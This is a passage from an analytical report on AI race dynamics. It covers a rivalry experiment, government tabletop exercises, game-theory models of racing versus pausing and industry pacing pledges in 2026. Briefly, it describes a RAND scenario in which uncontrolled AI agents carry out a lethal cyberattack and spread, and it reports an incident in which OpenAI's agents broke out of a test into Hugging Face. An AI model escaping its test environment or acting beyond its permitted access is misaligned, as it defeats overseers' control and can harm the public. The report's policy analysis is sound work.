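The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, a rival's last choice being Unsafe multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to 65 percent. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, it multiplied the odds by about 2.7.

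These analyses are exploratory, because the researchers settled on them after the planned tests had failed. A researcher who tries 20 factors that have no real effect should expect about one to pass the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05 by luck. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the link with the rival's last move, but the size of that link depends on the method. The researchers had planned to use a type of regression that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. With that method, the coefficient drops to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057), which would move a player from 50 percent to only 57 percent. Some of the apparent reaction to the rival may just be a difference between reckless pairs and careful ones.

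The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. In the fullest regression, players chose Unsafe less when they were ahead and more when they were behind (coefficient per step of lead = −0.296, *p* = 0.048), but this result covers only rounds that followed a Safe choice by both players. The relationship in other rounds is the sum of this coefficient and others in the regression.

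| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Only the rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Only the player Unsafe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Among players who had chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. A simpler regression that estimates a single effect of position across all situations points in the same direction, but its coefficient of +0.106 is not statistically significant.

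The design makes it hard to study how being ahead or behind affects players' choices. Each Unsafe choice moved a player an extra half step, so a player's lead depended only on how many more times they had chosen Unsafe than their rival. If some people are reckless by temperament, they will tend to be ahead and keep choosing Unsafe, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind.

A player who is behind may take risks because they pay more, not out of fear. In the game, a player who was sure to lose the race could not suffer a setback, so choosing Unsafe earned more. In an AI race, however, a disaster could also harm those who are behind.

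Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population whose members copy strategies that earn more. When members copy success reliably, Unsafe choices almost vanish at a maximum risk of 90 percent, whereas the real players chose Unsafe more than half the time. The simulation comes close to the real players' behavior only if earnings barely affect whom members copy, so that a member switches to a strategy worth 10 points more only 52 percent of the time. The real players evidently weighed their payoffs much less carefully than the race models assume.

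The experiment had no comparison group that couldn't see a rival's progress, so it cannot show whether seeing it is an information hazard that makes people more reckless. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so the game leaves out the shared danger that gives rivals a reason to cooperate over AI. The players were online workers competing for a few pounds, without advisers to consult or voters to answer to.

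### Officials in simulated crises

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing tabletop exercise that began in 2018, has players act as governments and AI developers racing toward advanced AI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the world's most advanced chip factories.

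In the formal race models, a party can change only its own precautions, whereas the American team tried to slow its rival down. Knowing that a rival is close could lead to sabotage, export controls or war even if nobody cuts back on safety. The game is weaker evidence about the consequences of such moves, because the moderator decided how much the chip ban raised the risk of invasion. Its designers also meant it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which may have shaped the rules.

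RAND has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. One scenario tests how people respond to news of a rival's plans. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which participants advised the US president after intelligence agencies learned that China was starting a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Later in the exercise, a leading American company said it had already reached AGI and asked for government support.

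Participants drew different conclusions from the same intelligence. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an edge favored a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Participants also had to judge whether the claims about AGI were true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

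In another RAND scenario, officials saw evidence of dangerous AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report in the same series, describes four runs held in 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials, and most of the rest were analysts. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had taken over vehicles, robots and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

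Participants did not yet know who was responsible for the attack, and they said the right response depended on the answer. They would treat a Chinese attack as an act of war and move to preempt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China while working closely with it. A dangerous capability could thus push the same officials toward cooperation or conflict, and a government that wrongly blamed its rival might attack the country whose help it needed.

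European officials had similar difficulties in a scenario about AI misuse. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials could not independently assess the model's risks and had to rely on its developer, which had an interest in playing them down. They debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries. They saw a need for international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis.

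Midway through, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Until then, the governments could hope to contain the danger by pressuring one company that depended on their support, but they lost that leverage once a rival had caught up.

These exercises are better at revealing options and disagreements than at measuring how often officials would choose each course. The RAND sessions lasted two hours, and participants did not face the consequences of their recommendations. Predd and colleagues do not say how many participants favored acceleration or how many favored an understanding with China. The exercises also had no comparison group that received different information.

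### Are close races the most dangerous?

Some American politicians see the race as close. Defense One (2026) reported in July on a war game in which members of Congress faced AI-enabled cyberattacks. Representative Michael McCaul, whose committee had been briefed on Anthropic's Mythos model, said that China was three to five months behind and that this was "not very long, in my judgment." His urgency is consistent with strengthening cyber defenses as well as with developing AI faster.

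The model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts that a leader takes fewer precautions as its visible lead shrinks. The experiment cannot confirm this because its regressions fit a straight line from far behind to far ahead, which cannot show whether players took the most risks when they were level. Players responded more clearly to what their rival had just done than to who was ahead. The model cannot represent that response because each team chooses its level of safety only once.

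In the RAND exercise on China's AGI program, participants who thought that being first would bring an advantage favored a more aggressive response, which fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' emphasis on decisiveness. But the exercise did not vary the size of China's lead or deficit, so it cannot show whether a closer race would have made participants more aggressive.

A direct test would assign head starts at random, so that being ahead was no longer a sign of recklessness. It would also hide the rival's progress from half the pairs and make a disaster harm both players. If narrow, visible gaps are as dangerous as the model of Armstrong and colleagues implies, nearly level pairs should choose Unsafe more often when they can see each other's progress than when they can't.

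## How beliefs about danger change the incentive to race

Even a government that knows exactly where it stands in a race must decide whether winning is worth the risk. That depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be and how much it thinks it would lose if a rival won. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a catastrophe is never worse than the worst kind of defeat. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit to find out when fear of losing control outweighs fear of losing the race.

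### The choice between racing and pausing

In a model published in May 2026, two states each choose whether to race or pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. If there is a catastrophe, both states get −*C*, where *C* is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence and has no upper limit. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, while a state that pauses and wins never does. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence, with full precautions.

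The 15 percent figure is largely an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale, but those answers are consistent with many different average estimates.

Who wins also depends on the capability gap Δ and on σ, which Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/[1 + exp(−Δ/σ)]. If one state races while its rival pauses, the gap shifts by 0.15 in its favor. Between equal states with σ at 0.1, that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

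The model has four possible outcomes. When *C* is low, both states race, and when it is high enough, both pause. Between those extremes, equal states play a trust game. If one state is well ahead, there can instead be an outcome in which only the laggard races. The leader expects to win anyway and prefers to do so safely, while the laggard's best chance is to cut corners. Applying their formulas to a few cases gives these ranges of *C*:

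| Case | Both race | Trust game | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| Equal states, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | never | above 5.9 |
| Equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | never | above 2.2 |
| Gap of 0.2, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

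Roussel and colleagues conclude that certainty about the possibility of superintelligence encourages racing. The table supports this in one sense, because lowering σ from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the value of *C* at which equal states are no longer bound to race. But one of the two states always wins in their equations, so σ cannot represent doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. It measures how unreliable a small lead is and is the inverse of decisiveness (*m*) in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an *m* of 10.

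Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible would discourage racing mainly because the money might be wasted. If both governments thought there was only a 50 percent chance that it was possible, the expected prize and the expected catastrophe from racing would both halve, so the thresholds would not change.

### When the danger and the prize grow together

In a simplified version of the model, two states are equal, a state that races alone always wins, and any racing brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning safely and an average payoff of 1 − *W*/2. A state that races alone gets an average of 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If its rival holds back, a state therefore does better by also holding back only if *C* exceeds *W*/0.3 − 1. This threshold is 2.33 when *W* is 1 and 0.67 when *W* is 0.5.

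Suppose a government puts *C* at 1 and *W* at 0.5, so it will hold back if its rival does. A demonstration of a powerful new system then convinces it that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as it had thought, but also that the winner would take everything. *C* rises to 2 and *W* to 1, which raises the threshold to 2.33, so the government races even though it fears the technology more than before. News that AI is powerful can therefore make a government more or less likely to race, depending on how much it changes each belief. In this illustration, *C* has to rise by 0.33 to offset each rise of 0.1 in *W*.

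The probability of catastrophe matters as much as its severity. When *W* is 1, a government that believes racing has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe will hold back only if *C* exceeds 9, while one that believes the chance is 30 percent will hold back if *C* exceeds 0.67.

Katzke and Futerman argue that any government that thinks the matter through should raise its estimates of the prize and the danger together. The illustration partly supports this, because *W* stops at 1 while *C* can keep growing. But a government may regard defeat as worse than the model allows. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". If a government in the illustration considers defeat exactly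 as bad as catastrophe, it races no matter how large *C* is.

That result depends on what restraint leads to. In the illustration, two states that hold back still face an even chance of defeat, because one of them eventually wins. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* instead models a mutual pause that leaves the world as it is. A government that joins the pause no longer risks defeat, so its choice to stay in depends only on how the gain from winning compares with the risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk of catastrophe is enough to make pausing the best choice when the other side pauses. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1 percent risk is enough. Fear of defeat therefore undermines an agreement to proceed slowly much more than an agreement to stop, provided the stop lasts.

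*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar calculation, assuming that the risk of doom is at least 10 percent and that victory is worth at most 1.5. A state would then need odds of about 3 to 1 in its favor before breaking an agreement looked rational. That figure follows if cooperation is worth 1 and both defeat and doom are worth nothing, since the chance of winning must exceed 1/(0.9 × 1.5), or 74 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the value assigned to victory. If victory were worth 5, a 22 percent chance of winning would be enough.

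### If the rival is already racing

Danger may not affect the choice of a government that is sure its rival will race. In the illustration, holding back against a racing rival is worth 0.85(1 − *W*) − 0.15*C*, and racing is worth 0.85(1 − *W*/2) − 0.15*C*. The catastrophe term, 0.15*C*, is the same in both, so racing is better for any *W* above zero.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) uses this cancellation to argue against deterrence. Suppose AGI costs 1 to deploy and is safe with a probability of 85 percent, second place is worth nothing, and each side loses 20 in a catastrophe. By Tan's formulas, leading beats following, and each side rushes to deploy, once safe AGI is worth more than 1.18 (1/0.85). But deployment has a positive expected value only if safe AGI is worth more than 4.71, which is (1 + 0.15 × 20)/0.85. Tan calls the range between these values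 the "suicide region". If each side instead lost 40 in a catastrophe, the upper limit would rise to 8.24 and the lower would stay at 1.18, so a worse catastrophe only widens the range in which both sides race at an expected loss.

Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each side trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Suppose a government believes its own AGI would be safe 85 percent of the time and its rival's 75 percent. By its own estimate, deploying first cuts the risk of catastrophe from 25 to 15 percent, and the worse the catastrophe, the more that reduction matters. Both sides can believe they are the safer one, though at most one is right. Tan calls this incentive to deploy first the savior premium.

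The cancellation depends on the assumption that holding back does not reduce the risk. In Tan's model, if one side waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment. Tan defends this by distinguishing a race already under way from the earlier stage that Abraham and colleagues study, when countries can still choose whether to accelerate. But a race can be under way for years before anyone is ready to deploy, and either side can change course in that time. In the full model of Roussel and colleagues, *C* matters even against a racing rival, because a state that pauses still has some chance of winning, and would then win safely.

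*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, and the risk generally grows with the gap. If the leading firm stops, the risk falls as safety research catches up. At low levels of risk, the firms only race. At moderate levels, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium.

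In this model, firms weigh the danger of racing against the extra growth it brings, so the danger does not have to be enormous for them to hold back. Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both firms raced, and safety research advances at half their top speed. Keeping pace with safety research would give 10 percent growth, so restraint can hold only if racing carries at least about a 10 percent risk of disaster each year. The firms count only their own lost profits, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

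Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether danger can restrain a race, mainly because they disagree about whether one side can make the world safer by slowing down. The side that is ahead is more likely to be able to do this than the side that is behind. In both models, the players have accurate knowledge of the risk, which no government or company has.

Tan also concludes that "warning shots", disasters that do not threaten humanity's existence, will not slow the race, because the prize for winning remains. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues instead that a crisis could lead to global coordination. A warning shot might raise *C*, and if both governments saw it, it would also be common knowledge. In a trust game, that could make each more confident that the other would hold back.

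### Whether leaders have become more afraid

Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger from AI is rising and that a moratorium may therefore be closer than people assume. They cite opinion polls, the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and a statement two months later that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. For governments, they cite President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to form in May 2024.

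This evidence weakly supports a claim about leaders in 2026. The signatories and poll respondents do not decide whether a country races, and single polls cannot show a trend. The most recent of the government actions came two years before the paper appeared, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals its developers intended. Two of the moratorium paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their affiliation is a reason to check their reading of the political trend, though it does not make their mathematics wrong.

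Roussel and colleagues' conclusion also assumes that the other variables stay constant, but *W* may have risen too. They mention that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Governments that see companies spending this much may become more worried about the technology and more convinced that they must not come second.

The leaders of AI companies show that people can see great danger in AI and still race to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects their statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk has indicated that he is taking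 part because he thinks the race would happen without him.

Musk's reason fits a player in the trust game who expects others to race, but it also fits Tan's model and simple ambition. A better test is what such leaders say about slowing down together. In September 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. Their statements suggest that they prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. However, voicing support commits them to little, and players in a prisoner's dilemma would have the same preference.

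### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Even governments that agree on how bad a catastrophe would be may not know how far they can go before causing one. Economists have studied this problem in experiments on climate change, and some AI researchers now draw on the results. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, every member lost a large sum. Before buying, the students announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding pledge of their own.

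| What the students knew | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips needed, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 chips needed, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 chips needed, loss of €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was 150 and everyone else did their part, a student who held back one expensive chip saved €1 and lost €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range cut the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The chip cost €1 and was worth €2 to the group, but only €0.20 to the student who bought it, counting €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 that every chip paid. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turned a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. It also made pledges unreliable. When the threshold was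 known, 98 percent of students contributed at least what they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82 percent contributed less.

A little uncertainty did less harm. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges for the tipping point, all centered on 150 chips. When the range was 145 to 155, four of the ten groups were certain to avoid the loss, and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance. When it was 140 to 160, no group avoided it. These ranges are 10 and 20 chips wide, and the theory had placed the dividing line between them, at 15.8 chips. An extra chip is worth buying only if the range is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, which is 15/0.95.

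Narrowing the range of possible thresholds partway through the game can also help. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a ten-round version in groups of six. The threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, but halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $108 and $132. These groups cooperated more and were less likely to suffer the loss, though not reliably. Narrowing the range to $84 to $156 did not have this effect.

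Mengesha (2026) applies this research to AI in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* and writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation collapsed only when the location was uncertain. Every group succeeded when the size of the loss was uncertain.

Uncertainty about *C* may still be harmful for AI. In the experiment, a student who contributed nothing instead of a fair share saved €5.25, and the smallest possible loss was €10, so contributing made sense for any loss in the range, as long as the others did the same. Beliefs about AI are much further apart. An official who thinks that loss of control is science fiction and one who expects human extinction are on opposite sides of the threshold in Roussel and colleagues' model, and they would choose differently even if each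 trusted the rival to hold back.

The finding about the threshold's location probably applies better to AI. Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of an AI system, or whether there is a single such level. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, players did especially badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the odds of its possible values. Governments dealing with AI are closer to that position. If the finding holds for them, general agreement that AI is dangerous would produce declarations and weak pledges, and research showing that specific capabilities bring loss of control close would do more to help them coordinate.

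There are two reasons for caution in applying these results to AI. First, according to the formula for the dividing line, cooperation can survive more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, cooperation should have survived a range of 158 chips, wide enough to include the case in which every group failed. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this, as they never set the loss above €20, but extinction would be a far greater loss. Second, cooperation on AI is harder because a state that breaks a moratorium might come to dominate its rival, whereas a student who contributed nothing saved a few euros and gained no power over the rest of the group.

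### When nobody knows who would win

Some also argue that not knowing who will benefit from the rules makes agreement easier, because it gives people a reason to choose rules that are fair to everyone. Political scientists sometimes call this a veil of uncertainty. The climate experiments do not contradict this argument, because they concern a different kind of ignorance. Barrett and Dannenberg's students all had the same money and the same choices, so none of them had an advantage over the others, known or unknown.

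Roussel and colleagues conjecture that states would find a moratorium easier to sustain if they were less sure who was ahead. Their formulas support this in at least one case, where the gap is 0.2, *W* is 1, σ is 0.1 and *C* is 2. If both states know which of them is behind, the laggard races, because it would pause only if *C* exceeded 3.6. If each thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the laggard, the possibility of already being ahead makes a gamble less attractive. The threshold then falls to about 0.7, so each state will pause if it expects the other to.

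The United States and China are not in that position. Each can estimate the other's progress from public models and chip supplies, and American politicians already speak of a lead measured in months. Governments without good information may also guess. If two equal states in this example both wrongly believed they were 0.2 behind, each would join a pause only if *C* exceeded 3.6, instead of 1.6, the threshold for states that know they are equal.

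If both states wrongly believed that they were 0.2 ahead, each would expect to win a slower contest, so each would join a pause at any value of *C*, provided it expected the other to pause too. This holds only if the contest continues during the pause. If restraint froze both programs, a state confident of winning would be giving up an expected victory, and in the calculation with odds of 3 to 1, the confident state breaks the agreement. A government that thinks it is ahead would therefore be the hardest to persuade to accept a freeze, while one that thinks it is behind would be the hardest to persuade to accept an agreement to proceed slowly.

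## How seeing a rival hold back makes restraint possible

Some company leaders say they would hold back if their rivals did the same. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why firms that want to coordinate find it hard. In their account, coordination depends on how quickly a firm can see that its rival has stopped, and on how much it trusts the rival to stop at all.

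### What company leaders promised in 2026

In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

In July, OpenAI paused its own model training after an accident in which its agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman said that the incident forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Late that month, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee,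 told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps toward slower growth in AI capabilities. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Governments would help them, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, and called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. He added that pacing did not mean halting training.

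His rivals replied within hours. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access (NDTV, *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI*, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). The same article noted that antitrust enforcers might not let competitors slow down together. Hassabis also connected the essay to his own proposal for an industry body that would test frontier models before release (Sharma, *From AI race to AI brakes*, 2026).

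Amodei and Altman had agreed to let outsiders watch, a much smaller commitment than slowing down. Musk offered even less support, saying that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects the public from its misuse, but companies keep racing and find it harder to see each other's progress.

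President Trump had blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears about AI (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*). On September 29, he signed an accord with six AI companies. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic's evaluators had started work by mid-October. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposed a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. At the end of that month, OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies use a shared measure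 to limit capability.

### A race in which each firm can see the other stop

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop. A firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on how advanced the leading technology is, and it rises or stays the same as that technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and both keep earning from what they have built.

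A firm that keeps advancing increases its profits by some percentage each year but puts all its future profits at risk. Fudenberg and Koh's stopping threshold is the point at which the yearly risk rises to equal the yearly profit growth a firm could get by continuing while an equally advanced rival stopped.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers them at 25 percent a year. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 5 percent a year and doubles every year. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then divide the race into three stages.

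| Years into the race | Yearly risk | What each firm wants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.3 | 5% to 25% | Both firms to keep developing |
| 2.3 to 3.3 | 25% to 50% | Both to stop, but to keep developing itself whatever the rival does |
| After 3.3 | Above 50% | To stop, provided the rival soon stops too |

No assurance can stop the race in its middle stage, which is a prisoner's dilemma, but rising danger turns it into a trust game in the last stage, when assurance can stop it. If each firm can observe the other perfectly, the race ends as soon as the trust game begins. If firm A stops at that point, firm B sees it at once. A rival that has stopped gives B the best possible conditions for continuing, but the risk still outweighs the profit, so B stops too. A can work this out in advance, so it loses nothing by stopping first. The proof assumes that both firms are rational and that this is common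 knowledge.

Perfect observation therefore limits the race but doesn't make it safe. In this example, both firms would prefer to stop together after 2.3 years, when the chance that disaster has already struck is 25 percent. They actually stop after 3.3 years, by which time the chance has risen to 48 percent. Observation doesn't help during the year between, because a firm that saw its rival stop would carry on and profit from its lead.

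### When news of a stop travels slowly

In practice a company would not know at once that its rival had stopped, so Fudenberg and Koh next assume that the news arrives after a random delay. Until then, a company that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. The company that stopped first loses ground in the meantime and is no safer, because its rival is still advancing the technology.

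Their worked example keeps the same effects on profit but assumes a constant risk of disaster, high enough that disaster comes after an average of one year of racing. Firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. If both firms stop immediately, each gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profit. If both race forever, each gets 1.18 years, and a firm that stops alone gets 0.74 years if its rival never notices.

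If news that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, racing forever is an equilibrium. Each firm expects the other to race, and neither gains by stopping because the other would notice too late. Disaster is certain in that equilibrium, but there are others in which both firms stop, so it is not inevitable. With faster news and full trust, both firms always stop eventually. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, so they may race past the threshold, but the expected overshoot shrinks toward zero as detection gets faster.

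Fifteen years is a surprisingly long limit for a technology expected to cause a disaster within a year. If the delay averages 15 years, the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of noticing before disaster strikes, but stopping together is worth so much more than racing that the chance is worth taking. The limit falls quickly when the danger is lower and firms are less patient. With a risk of 60 percent a year and a discount rate of 30 percent, the same formula gives 2.3 years.

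### How much trust it takes to stop

Firms may also doubt that their rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh model this by supposing that each firm might be a "crazy type" that races whatever happens. In AI, that could be a company or government that does not believe in the danger. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

Suppose two firms have agreed to stop on a certain date, and news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive. A firm can keep the agreement, or it can continue racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the rival is willing to stop, keeping the agreement is worth 10 and racing until there is proof is worth 5.5, because disaster may come before the proof does. If the rival never stops, keeping the agreement is worth 0.74 and racing is worth 1.18. Keeping the agreement is therefore better if the firm thinks there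 is more than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop.

Without an agreed date, one side has to stop racing first. Stopping first is worth 3.2 if the rival is willing to stop too, allowing for the time the rival keeps racing before it notices, and 0.74 if the rival is unwilling. It is better than racing forever only if the side that stops first sees more than about a 17 percent chance that its rival is willing.

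These two figures separate three ranges of trust. Below 9 percent, neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Between 9 and 17 percent, willing firms might stop together or race forever, and both outcomes are equilibria. Above 17 percent, a firm that expects its rival to keep racing does better by stopping first, so endless racing becomes unlikely. At 50 percent trust, two willing firms would race forever at most 4 percent of the time.

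Faster news changes the two requirements in opposite directions. Applying Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to other delays gives these levels of trust:

| Average time to notice a stop | Trust needed to stop together on an agreed date | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| None | 100% | 5% |

In a hypothetical case, two laboratories have agreed to stop on January 1, and each puts the chance that the other is willing to stop at 8.3 percent. If it would take four years to learn whether the other had stopped, waiting for proof would mean years of exposure to disaster, so each may as well stop as agreed. If it would take one year, the wait is short enough to be tempting, so each waits for the other and neither stops. If it would take six months, waiting is even more tempting, but a laboratory can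 now stop first and expect a willing rival to notice and follow in time. As transparency improves, the laboratories no longer stop on the agreed date once the average delay falls below about 28 months, and stopping becomes possible again only when it falls below about 7 months.

Restraint becomes possible again when the detection delay is 7 months, but it isn't guaranteed. With a six-month delay and this level of trust, the upper limit on the chance that two willing firms race forever is 90 percent, and instant detection lowers it to 30 percent. In this range, more trust helps far more than faster detection. Even statements that are easy to make, like those of September 2026, therefore have some value if they persuade rivals that a company takes the danger seriously.

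The levels of trust in the table are low because the example assumes that racing is extremely dangerous. If the risk were 60 percent a year and the discount rate 30 percent, companies facing a two-year delay would need 64 percent trust to stop together and 90 percent to stop first. Companies facing a less extreme danger would therefore need fairly high trust in one another. The table is more useful for showing the direction of the effects than for its exact numbers.

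The assumption that stopping is permanent is a poor fit for AI, since OpenAI's pause was temporary and any laboratory that keeps its staff and chips can start again. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the limit on the race no longer holds if firms can restart. Threats to resume could then keep a race going, but they could also support an earlier stop, because each firm would know that if it broke the agreement, its rival would resume too. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a risk that persists after both firms have stopped, as it might if dangerous systems stayed in use. Stopping would then prevent only further growth in the risk, so a severe but steady risk would give neither firm a reason to stop.

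### Letting a rival check without giving it secrets

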